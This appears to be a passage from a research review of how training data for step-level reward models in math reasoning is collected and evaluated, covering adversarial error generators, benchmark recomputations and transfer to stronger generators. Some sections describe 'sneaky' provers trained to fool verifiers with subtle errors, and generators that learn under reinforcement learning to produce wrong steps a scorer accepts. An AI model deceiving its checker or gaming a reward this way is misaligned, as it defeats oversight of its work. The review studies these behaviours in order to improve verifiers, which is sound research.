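Juneja and colleagues illustrate the adversary's progress with a problem about a die whose faces show 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double. If it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll is a 2. Two of the six faces show a 2 after an odd roll and one does after an even roll, so the answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

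After 500 training steps, the adversary wrote that the die has three odd and three even faces, a simple miscount. After 1,000, it misread the question and doubled every number following an odd roll. After 3,000, it worked out both cases correctly but took the plain average of 2/6 and 1/6, which gives 1/4. A plain average would be right only if odd and even rolls were equally likely.

The last error is much harder to spot because all of its arithmetic is correct. But one selected problem is weak evidence of a general trend.

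### The program that labels the steps

The labelling program doesn't use a language model. It first requires the new step to be between half and twice as long as the original, fairly similar to it in meaning, and different by an edit distance of at most 35%. It then checks whether the two steps' expressions agree, both symbolically and at test values. It also checks for illegal operations, unmet conditions of theorems, inconsistent units, and changes to numbers or to the roles of variables. If the program can't extract an expression, the symbolic check returns no verdict.

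Comparing a step with a reference can make a valid step look wrong. Suppose the adversary doubles both sides of 5x = 6x − 14 and writes 10x = 12x − 28. With all terms moved to one side, the equations become x − 14 = 0 and 2x − 28 = 0. They have the same solution, but the expressions on the left differ. A program that compares these expressions would label the new step wrong, reward the adversary, and penalise the scorer for correctly accepting the step.

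The checks can also miss a real error, which limits what the adversary can learn. For example, if a step keeps the original equation but gives a false reason for it, the checks may find nothing wrong. The adversary then gets −1 and learns to avoid such errors, while the scorer gets +1 for accepting the step. The adversary can therefore find errors that nobody listed, but only those that at least one of the existing checks detects.

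APRM's known failures are consistent with this limit. The trained scorer sometimes accepts solutions that apply a theorem whose conditions don't hold. One problem asks whether f(a) + f(b) + f(c) can exceed 3/2, where f(x) = x/(1 + x²) and a, b and c are positive numbers that add up to 3. It can't, because f is never larger than 1/2. The scorer accepted a solution that instead relied on Jensen's inequality, which requires a concave function, even though f is concave only up to √3. Juneja and colleagues suspect that an 8-billion-parameter adversary has difficulty producing such errors. The program may also rarely detect them, since a theorem's conditions are difficult to check automatically.

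Finding unlisted errors can be difficult for people too. In another failure, the solution applied the alternating series test to the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, whose terms don't change sign every time. The paper's comment on this example describes the series as conditionally convergent, but it diverges. The terms from n = k² to (k + 1)² − 1 all have the same sign, and their sum has an absolute value of about 2, so the partial sums don't approach a limit.

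The resemblance requirements also exclude errors that change the whole approach, leave out a case or develop over several steps. Even the step with the averaging error in the die example is nearly twice as long as the correct step printed beside it, so it would exceed the edit limit. The program presumably compared it with a different step, or used looser rules than the published ones.

APRM also penalises the adversary for straying from its starting model. With this penalty, the ideal probability of writing step a is

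$$\pi^*(a)\propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{V(a)/\tau},$$

where π₀(a) is the starting model's probability, V(a) is the step's average reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Among errors that fool the scorer equally often, the adversary therefore prefers those that Llama already tended to write.

At the published setting of τ = 0.01, however, an error that always fools the scorer gains a factor of e¹⁰⁰ over one that the scorer always catches. A separate bonus for variety reduces the exponent to 50, but the penalty is still very weak. The stronger limit is that the adversary has to write an error before training can reward it. Rewards for similar errors can make a rare one more likely, so the adversary can gradually extend the range of errors that the starting model writes, but it can't reach unrelated ones.

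Juneja and colleagues also offer a proof that the penalty prevents the adversary from collapsing onto a few errors, but it shows only that every error keeps a probability above zero. An adversary that repeated one error 99.99% of the time could still meet that condition.

### Recomputing the claimed gains

To test APRM, Juneja and colleagues had larger models write solutions one step at a time, with up to five attempts at each step under the scorer's guidance. They reimplemented the baselines on Llama-3.1-8B. The best trained baseline was ReST-MCTS, which gets its training data from tree search. They report that APRM beat it by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance-exam problems unlike the training data.

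The main results don't support either figure. The table compares the printed averages with the plain means of the five benchmark scores. The gains use unrounded means.

| Generator | ReST-MCTS, printed | ReST-MCTS, recomputed | APRM, printed | APRM, recomputed | Recomputed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 2.9 |
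| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 | 1.8 |

The average gain is therefore 2.3 points. Most of the printed averages seem to weight each problem equally, rather than each benchmark. The prompted baselines' scores are consistent with test sets of 250, 250, 236, 83 and 30 problems, and weighting by these sizes reproduces most of the printed averages. The same weighting gives 82.6 where the table has 72.6, so that entry is almost certainly a misprint. If all the averages are weighted this way, the average gain is 2.4 points.

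The misprint also affects a claim about larger generators. Juneja and colleagues report that ReST-MCTS falls 7.6 points behind prompting on Gemma-3-27B, and they take this as evidence that scorers trained on fixed data fail as generators grow. With the corrected entry, ReST-MCTS is 2.4 points ahead of prompting.

The recomputed gain is 3.1 points on JEEBench and 5.2 on OlympiadBench. In a draft passage in the appendix, OlympiadBench is the benchmark with the largest gain, so the final text may attribute the 5.3-point gain to the wrong benchmark. On MATH500, the test closest to the training data, APRM scores almost a point lower than ReST-MCTS.

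Gains only on less familiar problems are what we would expect if the adversary had widened coverage. But APRM and ReST-MCTS differ in their solutions, labels and training methods, so the adversary may not have caused the gains. The "Hard Neg." baseline is probably a closer comparison, since its name suggests training on difficult errors without an adapting adversary. APRM beats it by 3.3 and 5.6 points on the two generators tested.

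Other results need replication before anyone relies on them. Juneja and colleagues tested the method with parts removed. On all three benchmarks, the scores were 0.95 times the full method's without the variety bonus, 0.93 times without a special optimiser, and 0.92 times without either, to within about 0.1 point. Separate training runs rarely give such uniform proportions. The results on SciBench's science problems with Gemma-3-12B are similarly uniform, with APRM scoring 3% to 4% above ReST-MCTS in each of ten subjects.

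Juneja and colleagues also found that using a 13-billion-parameter model as the adversary helped more than using one as the scorer, and suggest that a larger adversary exposes the scorer to a broader range of errors. But the larger model was Llama-2-13B, which is older than Llama-3.1-8B and generally weaker at mathematics, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of a more capable adversary.

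### What the convergence theorem promises

Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. They also present a theorem that training converges to this equilibrium, with the remaining distance shrinking at a steady rate. Convergence relies on an optimiser that uses the previous gradient as well as the current one, which helps prevent the two models from cycling through strategies without settling.

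The convergence theorem assumes that the game is strongly monotone, which means roughly that the players' combined updates always pull them towards a single point. The paper infers this because each model's reward, including the penalties, is strongly concave in that model's own strategy, but such concavity doesn't guarantee strong monotonicity. Suppose one player chooses x and receives 3xy − x²/2, while the other chooses y and receives 3xy − y²/2. Each reward is strongly concave in the player's own number, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. But from x = y = 1, both players gain by raising their numbers, and they keep moving away from the equilibrium.

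This can't happen when the players' rewards are exact opposites, because the interaction terms cancel. APRM's rewards are not exact opposites, so its convergence would need a separate proof. The theorem also assumes that step probabilities are adjusted directly, whereas training adjusts a neural network's weights. Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

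Even at an equilibrium, the scorer would only do as well as it could against this adversary, with this program's labels. The theorem guarantees nothing about the errors that other generators make naturally.

### Sneaky provers that write whole solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies an earlier form of adversarial training to grade-school problems. A language model, the prover, earns rewards for writing convincing solutions, which must have right answers when its role is "helpful" and wrong answers when its role is "sneaky". A smaller model, the verifier, rates each whole solution. In every round, the researchers train a verifier on solutions from the provers so far, then train the prover against it.

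The label comes from the known final answer, so this method needs no program to judge individual steps. But to train a step scorer on these solutions, a team would still have to find the first error in each. The sneaky prover also gets no reward for reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the game does little to collect such cases.

Kirchner and colleagues give stronger evidence that errors become subtler than the die example does. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain only one, such as a sentence translated wrongly into an equation. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, which is consistent with most of each solution being sound. People working under a time limit also caught fewer flawed solutions in later rounds, though the researchers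 warn that this pilot study had design flaws.

The verifiers became harder to fool, even for newly trained adversaries with different reward rules. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation. Against a verifier with a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. This is good evidence that the verifiers resist related adversaries, but all the adversaries came from the same model family and attacked the same kind of problem.

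A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to it, although poorly chosen training settings could also be the cause. APRM's main experiments use the same 8-billion-parameter model for both players.

Training also worked less well when the reward prioritized being wrong over being convincing. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. APRM has a similar weakness, because its correct steps come from written reference solutions and its incorrect steps come from Llama. The resemblance requirements reduce this risk. The reward also reduces it, because an adversary whose style gives it away has to imitate the references to earn more.

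A sneaky model usually has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably. Kim and Lee (2026) therefore give the model the answer in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. In their experiment, the sneaky model needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Their main result, 56.9% accuracy compared with 22.3% for the older game, is about the honest solutions and doesn't measure how well the verifier finds errors.

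Some related games mainly improve the model that solves the problems. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a reasoner together with a model that scores parts of its reasoning, but uses only the reasoner after training. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains a solver against helpful and misleading critics, and reports that the solver also gets better at detecting wrong steps.

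Outside mathematics and code, reliable automatic checks are scarce. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a generator against a detector of false statements and rewards the generator using a frozen copy of the detector. Without an independent check, a false statement that the detector accepts can look the same as a true one.

### Rollouts as the judge

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also has an adversary corrupt single steps, but it uses rollouts to decide whether a new step is wrong. A generator continues from both the original and the corrupted step, and the pair enters the game only if at least 75% of the rollouts from the original reach the right answer and none from the corrupted step does. This test needs only a final answer for each problem, but it discards errors from which the generator can recover. The adversary also first chooses from five listed types of error for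 each attempt, so its search is more restricted than APRM's.

Chen and colleagues tested their scorer, which writes a short critique before its verdict, on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps from ProcessBench. Its average accuracy on the two kinds rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. The errors in ProcessBench are natural, so training on the adversary's errors transferred to natural ones.

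Most of the gain, however, came before the adversary had adapted to the scorer. The first round's errors came from an adversary that had learned to imitate wrong steps in PRM800K but had not yet trained against any scorer. Only the second round added errors from an adversary trained against the scorer, and accuracy then rose by 0.9 points. That round also added more data, so the gain may not come from the adaptation.

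The adversary can also fall too far behind the scorer to be useful. After the first round, it fooled the updated scorer with only 13.2% of its valid errors, and training the scorer on the results lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got the 77.7% by matching the new adversary against the original scorer, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

The scorer was also tested on DeltaBench, which includes long solutions by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. It was trained on short solutions from Qwen and Llama models, so this is a fairly direct test of how it handles unfamiliar reasoning. Its average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5% over the two rounds. The whole improvement came from accepting more correct steps (68.2%, up from 45.9%), while the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

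## How can one test whether new data has widened coverage?

*SPC*'s scorer improved its average accuracy on unfamiliar solutions but caught fewer of the errors in them. Most papers on data collection report a single overall figure, either best-of-N accuracy or F1 on ProcessBench. Either can rise even when the new data covers only reasoning the scorer already handled fairly well.

### A gap that best-of-N accuracy hides

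Suppose half of a generator's solutions are right, and one rare type of error makes up 1% of the wrong ones. A scorer accepts every right solution, 20% of the solutions with common errors, and every solution with the rare error. Best-of-N samples many candidates and picks at random among those the scorer accepts. One team collects more examples of common errors, which lowers the scorer's acceptance rate for them from 20% to 10%. Another team collects only examples of the rare error, and the scorer learns to reject it.

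| Scorer | Common errors accepted | Rare error accepted | Best-of-N accuracy | Picks with the rare error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 100% | 82.8% | 0.83% |
| More data on common errors | 10% | 100% | 90.2% | 0.90% |
| More data on the rare error | 20% | 0% | 83.5% | 0% |

The first team gains 7 points, although its scorer still misses the rare error every time. The error becomes slightly more frequent among the picks, because fewer other mistakes are picked in its place. The second team closes the gap in coverage and gains 0.7 points, or three or four problems out of 500. The standard error on a test of that size is about 1.7 points, so the team would probably not notice the gain.

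If the scorer instead ranked solutions with the rare error above correct ones, best-of-N would pick a solution with the error on about 4% of problems when choosing from 8 candidates and 27% when choosing from 64. A scorer that looks safe in a test with 8 candidates may therefore be unsafe when used with many more.

A scorer can also do well on best-of-N by judging answers instead of steps. Four of the scorers that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40% of solutions. New data could make such a scorer better at recognising wrong answers without improving its judgement of the earlier steps.

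### How much of ProcessBench is familiar

ProcessBench tests error-finding directly, and 2026 papers such as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* still rely on it. But its problems and solutions overlap considerably with common training data. PRM800K uses problems from MATH, one of ProcessBench's four sources, and the Math-Shepherd data uses problems from two of them, MATH and GSM8K, as *FreePRM* (2025) notes.

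The generators overlap too. By Zheng and colleagues' counts, Qwen models produced 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions and Llama models produced the other 1,066. Two of the twelve generators, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, produced 768, or 23%. The same two models produced the pool of a million solutions from which ActPRM selects by the scorer's uncertainty, and part of the training data for the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scorers.

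Developers take care not to repeat test problems in the training data. Zheng and colleagues removed ProcessBench's problems from PRM800K before training their scorer, and Duan and colleagues removed them from ActPRM's pool. This prevents a scorer from memorising the test problems, but a new problem from the same generator can still lead to familiar reasoning and mistakes.

Zheng and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide every solution into steps again. Some generators had written many short fragments and others a few long paragraphs, which made consistent annotation difficult. The new division helped the annotators, but it removed variation in step length that occurs when scorers are used.

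F1 on ProcessBench can't show which types of error a scorer has learned to find, because the annotators did not label error types, a task Zheng and colleagues considered intractable. The benchmark has 2,221 flawed solutions, so an error type that makes up 1% of them would appear about 22 times. If a scorer went from missing all 22 to locating them all, its accuracy on flawed solutions would rise by one percentage point, or about one standard error.

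A stricter cut-off can have a much larger effect. If a scorer passes 95% of correct solutions and locates the error in 40% of flawed ones, its F1 is 56. If a stricter cut-off changes these figures to 85% and 55%, its F1 rises to 67, although the scorer has learned nothing new. This matters in practice because *The Weakest Link Tells It All* sets the cut-off for some scorers by maximising F1 on ProcessBench's own MATH problems.

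### PRMBench and its rewritten solutions

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) labelled error types in *PRMBench*, a benchmark with 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels in nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and false statements made with confidence. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K, using a different prompt for each kind of error. The ninth category contains only correct solutions, written by a reasoning model, and tests whether scorers accept several routes to the same answer.

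Five volunteers checked 10% of the benchmark's cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. If the remaining cases are similar, up to 8% of the benchmark may have faulty changes.

Because these errors were inserted, the benchmark may favour scorers that learned to recognise a language model's edits by training on such errors. Training on PRM800K may also help, because Song and colleagues used solutions from both its training and test sets, so the scorer may have seen the correct originals. No experiment has measured either advantage, but a high score on PRMBench doesn't guarantee one on natural errors. PRISM, for example, trained a scorer to catch many more wrong steps on PRMBench without raising its F1 on ProcessBench.

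The categories also include redundant steps, which Song and colleagues count as errors while acknowledging that they don't affect correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49.0 on redundancy, about the same as random guessing, and 71.8 on statements that contradict established facts. Each score is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. The low score on redundancy may simply mean that the model learned to judge correctness, which is what its training labels marked.

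Song and colleagues compared seven scorers on PRMBench and in best-of-8. The two rankings were essentially unrelated (rank correlation −0.05), though seven scorers are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below random guessing, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5. In best-of-8, Math-Shepherd did slightly better, at 74.3% to 73.4%.

PRMBench scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 6.40 compared with 0.81 for best-of-8. Song and colleagues take this as a sign of greater sensitivity. But they chose the weights in the PRMBench score to separate the models as much as possible, so some of the spread comes from the formula.

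PRMBench is still useful alongside ProcessBench because its solutions come from other generators. When Duan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on solutions selected by ActPRM, its F1 on ProcessBench rose from 73.5 to 76.0 and its PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 66.7. Shared generators can't easily explain the PRMBench gain. But the gain may come from extra training rather than from selection, since there is no comparison with a scorer trained on an equal number of random solutions.

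### Holding out a generator or an error type

In a stronger test, the team deliberately removes one kind of reasoning from the scorer's starting data and confirms that the scorer then fails on it. The team uses each collection method, including random choice, to select new data from the same pool with the same labelling budget. It then retrains a scorer on each selection and compares the scorers on fresh examples of the removed kind of reasoning.

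A team that holds out a generator should keep the problems the same. If the problems change too, a low score could come from harder problems instead of the new generator's style of reasoning. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps, since models of different families and sizes solve the same question differently.

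ProcessBench could already support part of this test, because it records which generator wrote each solution. A team that trained only on Qwen solutions could report F1 separately for the 1,066 Llama solutions without any new labels. Of these, 741 are flawed, which is enough to estimate accuracy on flawed solutions to within about 4 percentage points. Duan and colleagues report F1 for each source of problems, but not for each generator.

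*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) comes close to a held-out generator test. It trains scorers on solutions by Mistral models and uses them to choose among solutions by two other generators, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL and OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B. The step scorers still improved the choice of answers, but the outcome scorers became less reliable. Scorers trained on a weaker model's data could be exploited when they judged a strong generator. The experiment measured only best-of-N accuracy, so it doesn't show which unfamiliar errors the scorers caught.

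Holding out an error type would test coverage more precisely. The team can count how many more examples of that error a collection method sends to the labellers than random choice does. The team would still need to check that the retrained scorer catches the error in new solutions, because even many examples may improve the scorer very little if they come from a few similar problems.

When a method inserts errors, someone outside the team should choose which error type to hold out. If the team knows the type, it can add a rule or a prompt for it, and the test would then measure only whether the scorer can learn from examples of a known error. Related errors also make it hard to create a real gap, because a scorer that has never seen a wrongly expanded bracket may learn to catch one from examples of other algebraic slips.

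Existing benchmarks offer possible categories. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), for example, groups its tests by pattern of reasoning. But each category needs enough examples to reveal a change. *ProofVerifier* (2026) tests a model that judges whole proofs and breaks down its accuracy on 97 flawed ones by type of error. For proofs that rely on unjustified assumptions, training raised accuracy from 53.3% to 61.7%. That category has only about 15 proofs (15.5% of the set), so the gain amounts to little more than one proof. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% would take roughly 80 examples of the held-out error.

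A comparison at equal budgets also needs to count the work of labelling. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained scorers on 400,000 examples each from PRM800K, the Math-Shepherd data and a filtered combination of the two. The filtered set gave the best accuracy when the scorers chose among candidate solutions to mathematics problems. But its filter keeps a step only if several language models agree on where the error is, which requires extra judgements and also improves the labels. The three scorers therefore trained on equal amounts of data but unequal amounts of labelling work, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of wider coverage from that of cleaner labels.

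### From mathematics to code

Chen and colleagues also tested a new domain. They trained one 72-billion-parameter scorer on mathematics and another on code, both from the same base model, and used both to select among programs written by three generators. The table shows unweighted averages of the results on four coding benchmarks, in percent. The two Coder models generated eight candidates per problem, and QwQ generated four.

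| Generator | One solution | Majority vote | Mathematics scorer | Code scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics scorer beat the code scorer on average for every generator, though the code scorer did better on one benchmark, MBPP+, for two of the generators. This is good evidence that a scorer trained on mathematics can help choose programs, but weaker evidence that mathematics data covers the reasoning in code.

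The base model probably knew a lot about programming before either scorer was trained, and Chen and colleagues don't report how well it chooses programs without step-scoring data. The code scorer may also have been a weak baseline, because language models wrote and labelled its training solutions. Most importantly, the test checks only whether the chosen program works. A scorer could pick working programs while missing most of the faulty steps in the reasoning that led to them.

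### Measuring coverage directly

A team can also examine the data directly, without testing a scorer. The simplest way is to count the error types in the data before and after collection. The count depends on how finely the team divides the types, and it can't include a type that nobody has thought of. A large increase may also be useless if the scorer already caught the newly added types.

Another measure uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. If h is the embedding of a new solution and μ is the average embedding of the training data, their cosine distance is

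$$d = 1-\frac{h\cdot\mu}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

A distance near zero suggests that the solution is familiar, but a solution can be close to the average embedding without resembling any training example. If half the training embeddings are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5). A new solution at (1, 1) then has a distance of zero although it matches no training example, while every training example has a distance of 0.29. Measuring the distance to the nearest example would fix this, but a right step and a wrong one can still look almost the same. In the algebra example from the introduction, 5x = 6x − 14 and 5x = 6x − 7 differ in one number.

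*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reward models that judge whole responses. When the paper trained generators more conservatively, their responses moved closer to the average of the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed more about them. Disagreement is not the same as error, but the result suggests that closeness to that average does not prove the scores are reliable.

Chen and colleagues measured the similarity between mathematics and code solutions using a model's gradients, which show how strongly each of its weights affects the output for a given text. The similarity was 30.95 for solutions chosen by their scorers and 26.75 for solutions chosen without a scorer. They conclude that the scorers tend to choose similar patterns of reasoning in both domains, such as rethinking an earlier step. But this tendency doesn't show that the scorers score those patterns correctly.

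A team could also measure how probable a step is under a reference model, such as the generator behind the original data. A very low probability suggests that ordinary sampling would rarely produce the step. But probability depends on length and wording as well as on the mathematics. A step of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, has a probability of about 0.1%. Averaging over tokens corrects for length, but an ordinary calculation in unusual words would still look new.

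None of these measures shows that the scorer fails on the new data. Training loss comes closer to showing this because it compares the scorer's predictions with labels. When ActPRM compared 256,000 selected solutions with the same number of random ones, the loss on the selected set stayed about 0.05 higher. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected data is more informative. However, the method picks solutions that the scorer is unsure about, so we would expect a higher loss, and wrong labels can also raise it.

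### What a convincing result would report

A team claiming wider coverage should name the gap before collecting data and use independent labels to show that the original scorer fails there. It should then collect targeted and random data at the same labelling cost, train a scorer on each over several runs, and test both on new solutions from the gap.

The results should report each kind of mistake separately. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes passing a flawed solution, rejecting a correct one, and locating an error at the wrong step. Reporting all three would show whether the scorer had only become stricter. Reporting them for familiar kinds of reasoning as well would show whether the scorer had become worse at what it could already do.

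If the scorer will guide reinforcement learning, the test should also include solutions generated during that training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in the checkers that supply rewards, found that a checker's errors change as the model generating the solutions improves. A checker's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy later in training.

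No study found so far reports all of this. Duan and colleagues compare selected and random data at an equal budget, but only on ProcessBench. *SPC* includes unfamiliar generators and reports accuracy on correct and wrong steps separately, but its later rounds also add data. Pisano and Navigli hold out an entire type of planning problem, though its errors are artificial. Chen and colleagues test a new domain but don't check whether their scorers find the faulty steps.

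## Can data from today's models prepare a scorer for stronger ones?

A scorer that covers one generator's reasoning well may still fail when a stronger model replaces that generator. At first, there are no labelled solutions from the new model, so the scorer has to rely on what it learned from older models.

### What a low error rate on the old generator guarantees

Let p(x) be how often the old generator produces a pair x of prefix and step, q(x) how often the new generator produces it, and e(x) the probability that the scorer misjudges it. The scorer's error rate on the new generator is then

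$$\sum_x q(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,e(x)\;\le\;\max_x\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\sum_x p(x)\,e(x).$$

The last sum is the error rate on the old generator, so the error rate on the new generator is at most the old rate times the largest ratio of new to old density. If the old rate is 1% and no pair becomes more than 30 times as common, the new rate is at most 30%. If the new generator produces pairs that the old one never produces, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

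This bound is a worst case. The error would reach 30% only if all of the scorer's mistakes fell on pairs that become 30 times as common. This would happen if one kind of step made up 1% of the old generator's output and 30% of the new one's, and the scorer misjudged every such step and nothing else. If the mistakes are unrelated to the ratio, the error stays at 1%. As long as the old generator can produce everything the new one does, the exact change in error is the covariance between the ratio and e(x), taken over the old generator's output. Reinforcement learning against the scorer tends to make this covariance positive, because the generator learns to produce more of the wrong steps that the scorer accepts.

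The bound is useless when applied to exact text. If the new generator makes each token of a 20-token step 1.19 times as likely, the ratio for that step is about 32, and a prefix can be thousands of tokens long. Grouping the pairs into kinds, such as wrongly expanded brackets, gives more sensible ratios, but it requires assuming that the scorer judges both generators' examples of each kind equally well.

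An overall error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most, which are the wrong steps a scorer accepts. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct step. If 20% of the old generator's steps are wrong and the scorer misses 30% of those, its error rate is 6%. If only 5% of the new generator's steps are wrong but the scorer misses 80% of those, its error rate falls to 4%, even though it now misses most wrong steps. A team should therefore apply the bound separately to wrong steps.

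The bound also assumes that a pair's correct label doesn't depend on which generator produced it. This holds for labels of whether a step is correct, but not for Monte Carlo labels, so a scorer trained on the old generator's rollouts may reject sound steps from which the new generator would easily reach the right answer.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

The covariance is probably positive in practice, because obvious errors seem to disappear first as generators improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters write solutions and judge one another's. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 2,347 mathematics problems. The judges read eight of these per problem, half right and half wrong where possible, and judged each solution as a whole without seeing the reference answer.

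Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed a similar decline, which also appeared on knowledge questions and verbal reasoning. The judges' ability to recognise correct solutions changed much less, and rose slightly as the generators improved.

Harder problems are unlikely to explain the decline. Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems where every generator had written at least one wrong solution, and rejection rates showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and their similarity may explain part of the example above, but it can't explain a decline across judges from several model families.

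Misgraded answers could also exaggerate the decline, but probably not by much. If a generator is 95% accurate and the answer checker marks 1% of its correct solutions wrong, then 16% of the solutions marked wrong are actually correct. That is far too few to bring the rejection rate down to 17%, and the researchers used a second, model-based check to reduce such mistakes.

A judge with such a low rejection rate adds little to a strong generator. Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution. If a generator is right half the time and the judge rejects 68% of its wrong solutions, 76% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 26 points. If a generator is right 80% of the time and the judge rejects 17% of its wrong solutions, 83% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of only 3 points.

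To find out why detection declined, Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions. These became less frequent as generators improved. In the examples the researchers read, a strong generator would make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. The reviewing model may overlook more errors in well-written solutions, so the true decline in surface errors could be smaller than measured.

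If the explanation is right, data from a weak generator has many contradictions and too few coherent solutions that rest on one early mistake. But the judges in this study were general models prompted to assess whole solutions, so a trained step scorer might lose either more or less of its ability to find errors than they did.

Pandit and colleagues provide step-level evidence based on human labels. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged solutions by all three models. All three judges found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, which got only 4 of 72 entirely right. But a stronger model's errors aren't always harder to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest, although GPT-5 got more solutions entirely right.

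*Hard2Verify*'s strict labelling may exaggerate the difference between generators, because a judge that notices one obvious error can also reject every later step that builds on it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the longest solutions and probably produced many such steps. Comparing only first errors would remove this advantage.

### Reasons to expect some transfer

Old data can still be useful if stronger models make familiar kinds of error, only less often. On one olympiad problem in *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 applied Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result from number theory, but ignored one of the cases it needed to consider. Missing a case is also a common error in school algebra. A scorer that has learned to look for missing cases may notice this one, provided it can follow the surrounding mathematics. A small model's gain on *Hard2Verify* after training on PRM800K is consistent with this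 kind of transfer.

Checking may also be easier than solving, which could let a scorer keep up with a generator that is better at solving problems. Pandit and colleagues had each of their three models judge its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator.

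This comparison sets a low standard. If 60% of the steps in a solution are correct and the model approves every step, it judges 60% of them correctly, the same share it wrote correctly. To do better, it only needs to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. A model that caught one error in ten and never rejected a correct step would pass this test on every solution in which it caught an error.

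*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer more directly by training scorers on problems from the three easier levels of MATH and testing them on all five. The generators were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model. Weighting a vote among solutions by their scores beat an unweighted vote, and the advantage was larger on the two harder levels. Even a 7-billion-parameter scorer helped the 34-billion-parameter generator.

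With 1,024 candidates per problem, the larger generator reached 52.5% on MATH500, although the scorer had no labels from hard problems. An unweighted vote among 256 candidates reached at most 46.0%. The researchers found a similar effect in programming. Using an outcome scorer trained on introductory problems to choose among 16 programs, instead of taking one, raised a 34-billion-parameter model's accuracy on interview-level problems from 3.3% to 10.7%.

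Reinforcement learning transferred much less to hard problems. When Sun and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter generator with a scorer trained on the easy part of PRM800K, the generator's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, or about 7 more of the roughly 260 hard problems. Training on the final answers to easy problems, with no step scorer, reached 14.1% on hard problems, about 2 problems fewer. With different training data, accuracy on hard problems was 14.9% before reinforcement learning. The best method raised it to 16.0%, and one method that trained on all levels lowered it to 10.7%.

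In these experiments, the problems became harder, but the solutions didn't come from a stronger model. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and the scorer then judged the output of Llemma models that had learned to imitate them. The results are good evidence that a scorer can help on harder problems than those in its training data, but they provide little evidence about whether it can judge a generator stronger than the one that supplied that data.

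### Where transfer is likely to fail

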